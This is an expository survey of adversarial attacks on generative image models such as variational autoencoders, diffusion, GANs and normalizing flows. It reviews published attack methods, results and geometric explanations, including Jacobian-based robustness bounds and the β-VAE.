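# Adversarial examples for generative models and what they reveal about the geometry of learned representations

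## Autoencoders, diffusion models and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning model produces a wrong output. Researchers first studied these inputs in image classifiers, which assign a label such as "car" or "ostrich" to a picture. Generative models, which produce images, sound or other data, have the same weakness. An adversarial example can make an autoencoder return a different picture instead of reproducing a photograph, or make an image editor built on a diffusion model return a ruined edit.

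Such failures matter for security, but they also show how the models represent data. Many generative models first turn an input into a shorter list of numbers. If an invisible change to a photograph greatly changes that list, the model places two images that look identical to a person far apart. Researchers have proposed several geometric reasons for this. The network may amplify changes in some input directions much more than in others. Its internal space may contain regions where no training examples fall. Different features may share the same directions, or the set of inputs that the network assigns to one concept may extend in too many directions.

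### Autoencoders and latent codes

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps an input x to a latent code z, a vector that usually holds far fewer numbers than the input. The latent space is the space of all possible codes. The decoder maps z back to an output of the original size, called the reconstruction. Training adjusts both networks until reconstructions resemble their inputs.

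A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. If the code holds 64, the encoder has to discard most of the detail and keep what the decoder needs most. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) lists some uses of this design, including compressing images, removing noise from them, and editing them by changing individual numbers in the code. The decoder receives nothing about the input except the code, z, so an attacker who controls z controls the output.

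### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder puts no constraint on where codes lie, so a randomly chosen point of its latent space may decode to nothing recognisable. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced a version that can also generate new data, the variational autoencoder or VAE. Its encoder produces two vectors for each input, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Together they define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over codes, and the model draws a code from it:

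z = μ(x) + σ(x) ⊙ ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

Here ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, and N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The randomness enters through ε, outside the network, so training can use derivatives taken back through μ and σ to the encoder's weights. An attacker can take derivatives the same way back to the input pixels.

The VAE also assumes a distribution for codes before any input arrives, the prior, which Kingma and Welling set to N(0, I). Training then maximises, on average over the data,

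L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|x) is the encoder's Gaussian for input x, p(z) is the prior, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to x given the code z.

The first term measures reconstruction quality. It averages over random draws of z and is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original input. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, a high value means a small squared pixel error.

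The second term is a penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. For the Gaussians of a VAE it has a simple form:

KL = ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

with one summand per latent coordinate. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing. Moving the mean to 2 costs 2. Keeping the mean at 0 but shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 costs about 1.8. So the penalty grows when the encoder places codes far out or makes them precise, and both of those help the decoder to tell inputs apart. The two terms pull against each other, and training settles on a compromise.

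Adding these terms together has a probabilistic justification. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that their sum, L(x), never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the input. The gap is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the ideal one, which is the distribution of codes that the decoder and prior together imply for x. Raising L(x) therefore tends to improve both the generator and the encoder.

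The penalty acts on each input separately. The aggregate posterior, which is the encoder's distribution averaged over the whole dataset, need not match the prior exactly. The decoder has had little training in regions where the prior assigns probability but the encoder places few codes.

### Diffusion and latent diffusion

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise in many small steps. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), training takes a clean image x₀, picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε according to xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε. The fixed number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. A network called the denoiser is trained to predict ε from xₜ and t by reducing the squared error. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and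 runs the steps backwards. At each step it subtracts a scaled share of the predicted noise and, except at the final one, adds a little fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces one route from the VAE to this procedure and describes how many small denoising tasks together teach the model to turn noise into data. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), the best generators of images, audio and video now use this method.

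A latent diffusion model runs the same process on an autoencoder's codes instead of on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, train the autoencoder first, then leave it fixed and train the denoiser on its codes. The encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor such as 8, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 short vectors. Either a slight KL penalty or quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, keeps the codes from spreading without limit. After denoising, a single pass through the decoder produces the image. Working on codes greatly reduces computation, and one autoencoder can serve many diffusion models, but a weakness in a shared encoder carries over to every model that uses it. The weakness matters only when someone supplies an image, for instance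 to edit it, because generation from text alone begins with random codes and skips the image encoder.

### Perturbations and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep classifiers and named them. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a label of their choice. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label varied pictures as ostriches after changes that a person can hardly see. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable but left accuracy at 51 per cent, so the direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size.

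The change to the input is called the adversarial perturbation, usually written δ. In most later work, researchers set a maximum size for δ in advance, called the perturbation budget, and search for the most damaging δ within it. A norm measures the size of δ. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. An l2 budget lets an attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, while an l∞ budget allows a small change to every pixel.

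Digital images store each value as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly rescale these values to the range from 0 to 1. On that scale, an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by at most 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. Budgets from different papers are not always directly comparable. Some models, including the one by Ho and colleagues, rescale pixels to the range from −1 to 1, where the same eight steps equal 16/255. The same l∞ budget also allows a greater l2 length in larger images. If every value moves by 8/255, the l2 length is about 1.7 for a 32-by-32 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 28 for a 512-by-512 image.

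### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on robust classifiers. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Then the program repeats three steps:

1. Gradient: compute how the loss changes with each input value.
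2. Step: move each value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection: wherever the total change exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit.

For an l∞ budget, the new input is Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L)), where x′ is the current input, α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient and Π is the projection. If the budget is 8/255 and α is 2/255, five steps in the same direction would move a pixel value 10/255 from its original value, but the projection limits the change to 8/255. In practice, the program also keeps every value within the valid brightness range.

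The same loop works against an encoder if the loss is a distance between latent codes. The attacker can push the code as far as possible from its original position, or reverse the sign of the step to pull it towards the code of a chosen target. Both are latent attacks.

Because a gradient search can get stuck at a poor solution, Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar loss values, which suggests that a much stronger attack is hard to find by following gradients. But the perturbations they found were about as far apart as random points within the allowed perturbation size, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. At least for these classifiers, then, there are many separate directions in which a single image is vulnerable, and a description of the geometry that includes only one is incomplete.

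Despite this regularity, a failed attack does not guarantee that a model is safe. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined SABRE, a defence for classifiers. SABRE's developers had reported that attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded only 11 per cent of the time, but correcting one line of the evaluation code raised the figure to 100 per cent. The original evaluation had also left out adaptive attacks, which optimise the perturbation against the whole system, including the defence. Reports of low attack success on generative models deserve the same suspicion.

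### From labels to hidden representations

Early attacks tried to change the label a classifier assigns. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, targeted a hidden layer instead and did not use the label in the optimisation. Latent attacks derive from their method. Given a source image and an unrelated guide image, they searched within an l∞ distance of 10/255 of the source for an image whose activations at the chosen layer were as close as possible to the guide's.

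In a test on 100 random pairs of source and guide images, Sabour and colleagues found that the classifier never gave the altered image the source's label, and gave it the guide's label in 95 per cent of cases. They also used an existing technique to turn hidden-layer values back into pictures. The lower layers produced something like the source image, and the higher layers something like the guide. A classifier needs this technique to make its representation visible, whereas an autoencoder already has a decoder that does this. Kos and colleagues pointed out that the attack method applies directly to the latent code of a generative model, and the first attacks on VAEs used this idea.

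### What counts as success

A classifier outputs discrete labels, so an attack succeeds when it moves the input across the decision boundary between two labels. A reconstruction has no such boundaries. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* that any change to a VAE's input changes the output a little, and that the random draw of the code changes it even when the input stays the same. Judging whether an attack on a VAE has succeeded therefore requires choosing how much change in the output counts as a failure.

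One way to measure an attack's success is by distance. The experimenter can measure how close the reconstruction comes to the attacker's target image or, if there is no target, how far it moves from the reconstruction of the unaltered input. Camuto and colleagues extend this to models with random outputs, calling a model "r-robust" to a perturbation if its output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the original. The experimenter must still choose r, and pixel distance matches human judgement poorly. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance without visibly changing its content.

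Kos and colleagues formally define an attack as successful if an "oracle" recognises the output as belonging to the class the attacker wanted. In practice, the oracle is a person who looks at the results, or a second classifier when there are too many to inspect. That classifier makes its own mistakes, and it may be least reliable on the odd, half-formed images that attacks often produce.

The remaining option is to test for harm in use, such as an edit the user has to throw away or a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place. This test comes closest to measuring what people care about, but harm depends on the application, so results for different systems are hard to compare. An attack's success rate against a generative model is hard to interpret without knowing which of these tests was used.

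### Steep directions and the data manifold

The Jacobian makes the idea of a weak direction exact. An encoder's Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which latent coordinate i changes as input value j changes. For a VAE, researchers usually take the Jacobian of the mean μ(x). Multiplying the Jacobian by a small perturbation closely approximates the resulting change in the code.

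Every matrix has perpendicular input directions along which it stretches or shrinks inputs by fixed factors, called its singular values. For example, a linear encoder with two inputs and two latent coordinates might have singular values 5 and 0.2. An input change of length 0.1 then moves the latent code by 0.5 if it is along the first direction and by 0.02, or 25 times less, if it is along the second. A change of the same length halfway between the two directions moves the code by about 0.35, almost entirely because of its component along the first.

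A random perturbation will often lie fairly close to the steep direction in two dimensions, but hardly ever with 3,072 inputs. If only one direction has a singular value of 5 and the rest are negligible, a random change of length 0.1 typically has a component of about 0.002 along it and moves the code by about 0.01. An attacker who uses the gradient to align a change of the same length with that direction moves the code by 0.5. This is a plausible reason why Szegedy and colleagues could fool a classifier with faint perturbations when heavy random noise had failed.

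Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much a network can amplify a change to its input. The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix bounds how much that layer can stretch any change, and the product of these bounds over all layers bounds the whole network. If the product is small, adversarial examples cannot exist. For AlexNet, the bounds for the eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. They warned that large bounds do not prove that attacks exist. The directions that successive layers stretch most need not line up, so the network may amplify changes far less than the product allows. The Jacobian at a particular input is more informative, though it holds only for small changes and differs from one input to the next. It can be used to derive the pullback metric, which measures the length of an input change by how far the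 code moves.

Singular values describe the network, but we also need terms that describe the data. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and researchers often assume that they lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. For example, pictures of a cup on a turntable under fixed light form a closed curve in pixel space, because the angle alone determines the image. If the brightness of the lamp also varies, the curve becomes a surface, and the intrinsic dimension of the set rises from one to two while the number of pixels stays the same. Turning the cup slightly moves the image along the manifold, whereas a perturbation that moves it off the manifold, such as faint speckle that no camera would produce, is called off-manifold.

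*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews a common explanation of adversarial examples, that they push inputs off the data manifold into regions the network learned nothing about in training. Experiments on hidden layers complicate this explanation. Sabour and colleagues tested whether the representations of their altered images differed from those of natural images. They fitted a flat approximation to the representations around each guide image, and separately compared the directions from each point to its neighbours. On both tests, the representations of the altered images resembled those of natural images near the guide. The altered images, which were photographs with a faint optimised pattern added, had presumably left the data manifold, but their representations lay among those of natural images. A defender who inspects only the representation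 would therefore find little sign of the attack, and a decoder given that representation would probably produce a clean picture of the wrong thing.

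## The first attacks on variational autoencoders

Kos and colleagues introduced their attacks with a compression scenario. Two people who exchange pictures over a network share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender transmits only each picture's latent code, and the receiver decodes it. An attacker has a copy of the same VAE but can't control the data they exchange. The attacker puts a slightly altered photograph of a kitten on a web page. When the sender picks that photograph and transmits its code, the receiver sees a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

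The sender sees only the original and the receiver sees only the reconstruction, so neither can notice the mismatch alone. They may be the same person, who compresses a picture today and opens the file next year. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle imagined the same attack on a contract, with the receiver getting a different contract from the one sent, in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018). This scenario was hypothetical at the time, but engineers have since built image codecs that work much like the shared VAE.

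Two groups developed attacks on variational autoencoders at almost the same time. Kos and colleagues had already circulated early drafts when Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) described a very similar method in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. Both groups adapted the hidden-layer attack of Sabour and colleagues.

### Three losses

Kos and colleagues tried three attacks. Each one searches for an altered image x* that minimises

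λ‖x* − x‖ + A(x*)

where x is the original image, A is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the input. There is no fixed perturbation budget here. The size of the change comes out as a result, and it differs from one attack to the next.

The classifier attack turns the problem back into a familiar one. The attacker freezes the encoder, trains a small classifier C on its latent codes, and then looks for an image whose code C assigns to the target label yₜ:

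A(x*) = H(yₜ, C(enc(x*)))

H is the cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier assigns more probability to the target label. The search doesn't use the decoder, so the code may not decode into anything sensible.

The VAE-loss attack works on the output. The attacker picks a target image, computes its reconstruction x̂ₜ once, and reuses the model's training loss with x̂ₜ in place of the input:

A(x*) = KL(q(z|x*) ‖ p(z)) + H(x̂ₜ, dec(enc(x*)))

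Every step of this search has to run the decoder as well as the encoder.

The latent attack ignores the output and measures only the distance to a target code zₜ:

A(x*) = ‖zₜ − enc(x*)‖

The attacker can target the latent code of a single image or the mean latent code of many images. Using a mean lets the attacker aim for a digit with a certain slant or thickness without having an image of such a digit.

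Tabacof and colleagues also attacked the latent code, but they minimized the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian for the altered image and its Gaussian for the target. This divergence gives more weight to a gap between the two means in coordinates where the target's Gaussian has a small standard deviation. A gap of 0.5 in one coordinate adds 0.125 to the divergence if both standard deviations are 1, and 12.5 if both are 0.1. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) still described the latent attack as the best-performing one on VAEs.

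### Judging the reconstruction

Kos and colleagues used the classifier C to evaluate thousands of attacks automatically. Applying C directly to the code of the altered image would be misleading, because the classifier attack optimises that code to fool C. They therefore encoded the image's reconstruction, dec(enc(x*)), and applied C to the new code. This second encoding raised the classifier's accuracy on adversarial examples by 60 per cent on average.

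They computed two success rates from these labels, and the two can differ widely. One is the share of reconstructions that C no longer assigns to the original class, and the other is the share that C assigns to the target class.

### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

The main experiments used a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a second network that classifies images as real or generated. Its reconstructions are sharper than those of a plain VAE. The table shows the average change to the input and the time needed for 1,000 adversarial examples on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from colour photographs.

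| Attack | MNIST: mean l2 change | MNIST: seconds | SVHN: mean l2 change | SVHN: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

On MNIST, the latent attack needed the smallest change and the least time, and the model reconstructed almost every image aimed at zero as a zero. The VAE-loss attack worked about as well but took three times as long. These changes were larger than the ones Szegedy and colleagues had used to reduce digit classifiers to zero accuracy. An l2 length of 2.96 over a digit's 784 pixels is a root-mean-square change of about 0.105 per pixel, compared with their 0.06 or so.

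On the house-number images, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero when judged by eye, compared with about 5 of 100 attacks using the VAE loss. The latent attack's success rate for zeros was lower by the automatic measure, between 48 and 71 per cent depending on the original digit. Kos and colleagues found no value of λ that made the classifier attack work on this dataset, so its small average change of 1.77 means little.

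The comparison between 85 and 5 is not quite fair, since the latent attack also made larger changes, 2.80 against 2.36. In a sample of 12 latent attacks, 11 decoded to a zero, but two of the inputs had been changed so much that they already looked like zeros to a person, and two more could pass for either digit. Even so, the latent attack shows that inputs with the desired reconstruction exist not much further away. The attack using the VAE loss therefore probably failed because its search did not find them, as it has to follow gradients back through the decoder as well as the encoder. Tabacof and colleagues had the same trouble when they attacked the output directly and only managed to blur it.

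On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the order was reversed. With the latent attack, most reconstructions resembled the target face after a mean change of 9.78. The VAE loss did better, with a mean change of 8.98. Faces have no natural classes, so these results were judged by eye, but they show that neither loss is better on every dataset.

As a control, Kos and colleagues added random noise to the digits, and the reconstructions hardly changed. But they matched the noise to a weaker, single-step attack rather than to the perturbations in the table, so the control is weaker evidence that direction matters than it could have been. The main results use the encoder's mean as the code. They also tested whether sampling the code instead would protect the VAE, but this made little visible difference on most examples, and the attacks generally still worked.

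### What the failures suggest about latent space

The classifier attack on MNIST reduced C's accuracy on the altered images to 0 per cent for nine of the ten target digits and to 1.98 per cent for the tenth. Yet many of the reconstructions were not the target digit. When the target was 4, no attack counted as a success on the second pass. Most of the images came out looking like a 5, and those that started as a 5 came out looking like a 0 or a 3.

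Kos and colleagues blamed the classifier, which sometimes confidently labels codes far from those of any training data. The decoder produces nothing plausible from such codes. This is early evidence for empty regions in latent space, and it shows that the encoder can map an altered image into them. The latent attack largely avoids the problem because its target is the code of a real image, or an average of such codes.

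Some changes of digit were also far easier than others. The classifier attack turned an 8 into a 0 in 84 per cent of cases, but a 0 into an 8 in only 1.2 per cent. Distance alone cannot explain this, because the distance between two codes is the same in both directions. But the two directions can differ in how steep the encoder is around the starting image, and in how large and well populated the target class's region is.

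Part of the asymmetry comes from the choice of target, though. When the latent attack targeted the code of one particular 8, the classifier labelled none of the reconstructions as an 8, whatever the original digit. Targeting the mean code of all 8s raised the success rate to between 12 and 100 per cent. On the house numbers, latent attacks succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases when they targeted a chosen 5, but in 5 to 14 per cent when they targeted a chosen 8. With one target image per class, it is hard to tell whether such differences come from the digit or from the particular image.

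### Are autoencoders harder to fool than classifiers?

Kos and colleagues considered their attacks very successful, while Tabacof and colleagues thought autoencoders much more robust than classifiers. Tabacof's group took 25 random pairs of original and target images from each of MNIST and SVHN and repeated the attack with 100 different penalties on the input change. For each run, they plotted how far the input had moved against how far the output remained from the target.

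The reconstruction moved towards the target almost in proportion to the change in the input, without the sudden jump the researchers had hoped to find. Once the altered image had nearly the same code as the target, further changes brought the reconstruction no closer. Small distortions of the kind that mislead classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and MNIST models were much more resistant than SVHN models.

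Tabacof and colleagues ran the same test on classifiers and did see a sudden jump in the probability of the wrong class. But the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities in its last step, changed in proportion to the input, just as the autoencoder's output did. With two classes, for instance, steadily raising the difference in logits from −3 to 3 raises the probability from about 5 to about 95 per cent, with most of the rise in the middle. So the two kinds of network may respond to perturbations in much the same way inside, and classifiers look more fragile partly because their last step turns a gradual change into an abrupt one. The straight trade-off also suggests that the encoder's steep directions remain steep over a long distance, not only right next to the image.

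Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues scored each curve by rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1 and multiplying the area under the curve by 100. A score near 100 means the output stays far from the target however much the input changes. They compared several VAEs on 20 image pairs from each of three datasets and found that no attack reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

This contradicts Kos and colleagues less than it seems. They counted any reconstruction that a classifier assigned to the right class, whereas the area score depends on how closely the output matches one particular picture. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues made this criticism of the classifier test, and added that it only works on data with labels. Kos and colleagues also allowed fairly large changes, as the ambiguous house numbers show.

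The most resistant model was DRAW, a VAE that builds an image over several steps and uses attention to work on one patch at a time. With 16 steps, it scored 95 against latent attacks, compared with 25 for a simple VAE. Against attacks on the output, DRAW scored only 47 and the simple VAE 27. Testing only the latent attack would have made DRAW look almost immune. As with the VAE loss on house numbers, a low success rate may only mean that the search used an unsuitable loss.

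### Attacks on other parts of generative models

All these attacks alter the input image to exploit the encoder, while the decoder correctly decodes the code it receives. An attacker who can intercept the code can target the decoder instead. In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) trained a VAE with 200-dimensional codes on CelebA and looked for a single vector that would give any face a smile when added to its code and remove a smile when subtracted. It worked on most faces. A separate classifier recognised the new expressions with average confidence scores of 0.98 for added smiles and 0.95 for removed ones, higher than for untampered reconstructions. Creswell and colleagues attributed this to the nearly linear structure of the latent space, where adding the same vector has a similar effect almost everywhere.

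In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) searched for a separate perturbation for each latent code. On MNIST, a perturbation budget of 1, equal to the prior's standard deviation in a single coordinate, was enough to turn digits almost entirely black. Deterministic autoencoders withstood these attacks slightly better than VAEs, though the gap nearly vanished on faces. Robustness also fell when training pushed the latent coordinates harder to vary independently, although other researchers had found that this protects against altered inputs.

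These opposite effects have a geometric explanation. The encoder and decoder together must roughly reproduce the input, so along the directions in which natural images vary, the decoder must undo what the encoder does. If the encoder shrinks a change tenfold, the decoder must stretch it tenfold. Making the encoder less sensitive can therefore make the decoder more sensitive, so a defence that protects one may leave the other easier to attack.

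An encoder's output can also stay nearly the same when its input changes in ways that matter. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gave the name Type I to attacks that exploit this, and Type II to the usual small-perturbation attacks. In one example, a classifier separated two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions with an error rate below 1 in 10,000 but used only 90 of the dimensions. Moving a point along the other ten took it from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output. *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied Type I attacks to VAEs. The attacks turned MNIST digits into meaningless patterns, with a root-mean-square change of 0.611 per pixel, while the reconstructions changed by only 0.059. Compression makes some of this insensitivity unavoidable. If an encoder maps 784 pixels to 50 numbers, small changes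 in at least 734 independent directions have no first-order effect on the code.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) usually have no encoder. Their generator does the job of a decoder, turning random codes into images, and is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) showed that a generator can be made to produce images of things absent from its training data. The attack took generators trained on everyday objects or house numbers and searched for codes that would reproduce faces, shoes or letters. A penalty kept the numbers in each code statistically similar to draws from the prior, and 99 to 100 per cent of the codes passed a test for this. Larger latent spaces and more varied training images made the attack easier. It failed on a generator trained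 on coloured MNIST digits, and some GANs with a different architecture also resisted it. Codes that pass the test may still be unlikely to arise by chance, but a defender cannot find all the bad codes by looking for unusual values.

Normalizing flows are generative models built from invertible steps, so each image has exactly one code, with as many numbers as the image. The model can therefore calculate the exact likelihood of an image, which is useful for spotting anomalies. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked that calculation, which relies on the encoder side of the model, the map from image to code. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower values mean more likely images. A flow called Glow averaged 3.4 on ordinary small photographs. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps raised the average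 to 2 million. They also altered an image of pure noise until it scored 4.2, close to the average for real photographs.

Pope and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly, in which the model is a linear flow, equivalent to fitting a Gaussian to the data. For an image at the mean, the most damaging perturbation points along the direction in which the data vary least. A shift of 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005 if the data have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, and by 50 if the standard deviation is 0.01. The encoder must give every direction the same spread in latent space, so it stretches the directions with the least variation most and is most sensitive to changes along them.

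## The β-VAE: how an encoder's local geometry sets its weak directions

The encoder of a linear flow has to give every direction the same spread, but the encoder of a VAE has more freedom. It can ignore a direction, or encode it with so much noise that the decoder learns little about it, and both choices reduce the KL penalty. The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the strength of this penalty adjustable. Training maximises

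L_β(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

A β-VAE with β = 1 is an ordinary VAE. A larger β pulls the encoder's distributions harder towards the prior and leaves the decoder with less information. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak trained such models on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Raising β from 1 to 10 cut the average KL term from 15.1 to 3.9 and increased the negative log-likelihood of test images from 233.9 to 250.6 (lower is better).

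The β-VAE was originally designed to learn codes in which each coordinate controls one visible property, such as hair colour. Models with a large β were also harder to attack in several experiments, so researchers used them to test geometric theories of why VAEs fail.

### A safety margin for random outputs

A classifier has a natural safety margin around each input, the radius of the largest ball within which its label never changes. A VAE's output is continuous and random, so Camuto and colleagues based its margin on r-robustness, their requirement that the output more likely than not stays within a distance r. If g is the decoder and z is a code drawn for the altered input x + δ, the VAE is r-robust to δ when

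P(‖g(z) − g(μ(x))‖ ≤ r) > 0.5

Here g(μ(x)) is the reconstruction of the unaltered input without sampling noise. The margin R(x) is the largest length such that the model is r-robust to every perturbation shorter than it. If the sampling noise alone scatters most reconstructions further than r, the model fails the test before anyone attacks it. For all other cases, Camuto and colleagues proved a lower bound:

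R(x) ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖_F

up to higher-order terms that vanish for small perturbations. The bound has three ingredients:

- σ_min is the smallest of the encoder's standard deviations for x.
- p is the probability that sampling noise alone leaves the reconstruction within r. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 1.28 for 0.9.
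- ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the mean μ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

Suppose p is 0.9 and the Jacobian norm is 2. If the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, the guaranteed margin is 0.1 × 1.28 / 2, or about 0.064. Raising that standard deviation to 0.5 raises the margin to about 0.32.

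The proof starts in latent space, where a share p of the codes drawn from the encoder's Gaussian decode to within r before the attack. A perturbation shifts this Gaussian. How far it can shift before fewer than half of the codes decode well depends on where the bad codes lie, so Camuto and colleagues assume the worst possible decoder, which fails everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the Gaussian's narrowest coordinate. The Gaussian's centre then lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary, and a shift of σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) moves the centre onto the boundary, so half of the codes fail. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, that shift is 0.128.

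A small input perturbation δ moves the encoder's mean code by about Jδ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. The length of Jδ is at most ‖J‖_F times the length of δ. If ‖J‖_F is 2, a perturbation must have length at least 0.064 to shift the mean code by 0.128.

A real decoder is unlikely to fail in exactly this pattern, so the true margin is usually larger. Camuto and colleagues estimated margins by attacking 25 images on each of five networks, and found the bound fairly tight and almost proportional to the estimates. The bound is still loose partly because it uses the Frobenius norm, which counts every direction, although an attacker needs only one. A Jacobian with a single singular value of 2 has the same Frobenius norm as one with twenty singular values of 0.447. But a perturbation can move the second model's code by at most 0.447 times the perturbation's length, so that model's guaranteed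 margin could be about 4.5 times as large.

### Noise and steepness

According to the bound, an encoder is safer when it adds more noise and when its mean responds less to the input. But noise also lowers p, which limits its benefit. Raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the margin by five only if p stays at 0.9. If p falls to 0.6, the probit drops to about 0.25 and the margin is back at 0.063.

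To test the effect of noise, Camuto and colleagues added a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviations on MNIST. Larger constants gave larger margins. They did not vary the Jacobian in the same way, because penalising its norm during training made the models generate worse images. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* later compared the two factors by setting the noise and a limit on the networks' steepness to fixed values. Changing the limit affected the margin far more than changing the noise, which made little difference.

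The bound also assumes that an attack changes the encoder's mean but not its standard deviation. Camuto and colleagues tested this with a "maximum damage" attack, which searches for the perturbation that changes the reconstruction most. They then fed the altered image only to the part of the encoder that computes the mean, only to the part that computes the standard deviation, or to both. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, most of the damage came from the change in the mean. The perturbations were allowed an l2 norm of up to 10, which is much larger than the bound covers and more than three times the average in Kos and colleagues' latent attacks on MNIST.

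Raising β changes both the encoder's noise and its steepness. Camuto and colleagues showed that, for a given decoder, the best encoder distribution is proportional to p(z) · p(x|z)^(1/β). Raising β shrinks the exponent, which weakens the evidence from the image and moves the distribution closer to the prior.

A case with one pixel and one latent coordinate makes the effect visible. Let the decoder output z plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1/99. The formula then gives:

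| β | Encoder's standard deviation | Slope of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The standard deviation rises and the slope falls, and both changes raise the bound as long as p stays high. Camuto and colleagues measured both trends in β-VAEs trained on MNIST, along with wider margins across the dataset. But when β is too large, the reconstructions become so poor that the model fails r-robustness even without an attack.

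### The most damaging direction

The Frobenius norm summarises the whole Jacobian in one number, so it gives no hint of which way an attacker should push. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, found the best direction for small perturbations from the pullback metric. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Fix the random draw ε. The code is μ(x) + ε ⊙ σ(x), and a small perturbation η moves it by about J_μ η + ε ⊙ (J_σ η), where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation.
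2. Square the length of this movement and average over ε. Each coordinate of ε has mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross terms disappear and ‖J_μ η‖² + ‖J_σ η‖² remains.
3. Write this sum as ηᵀGη, with G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ. The matrix G is the expected pullback metric.
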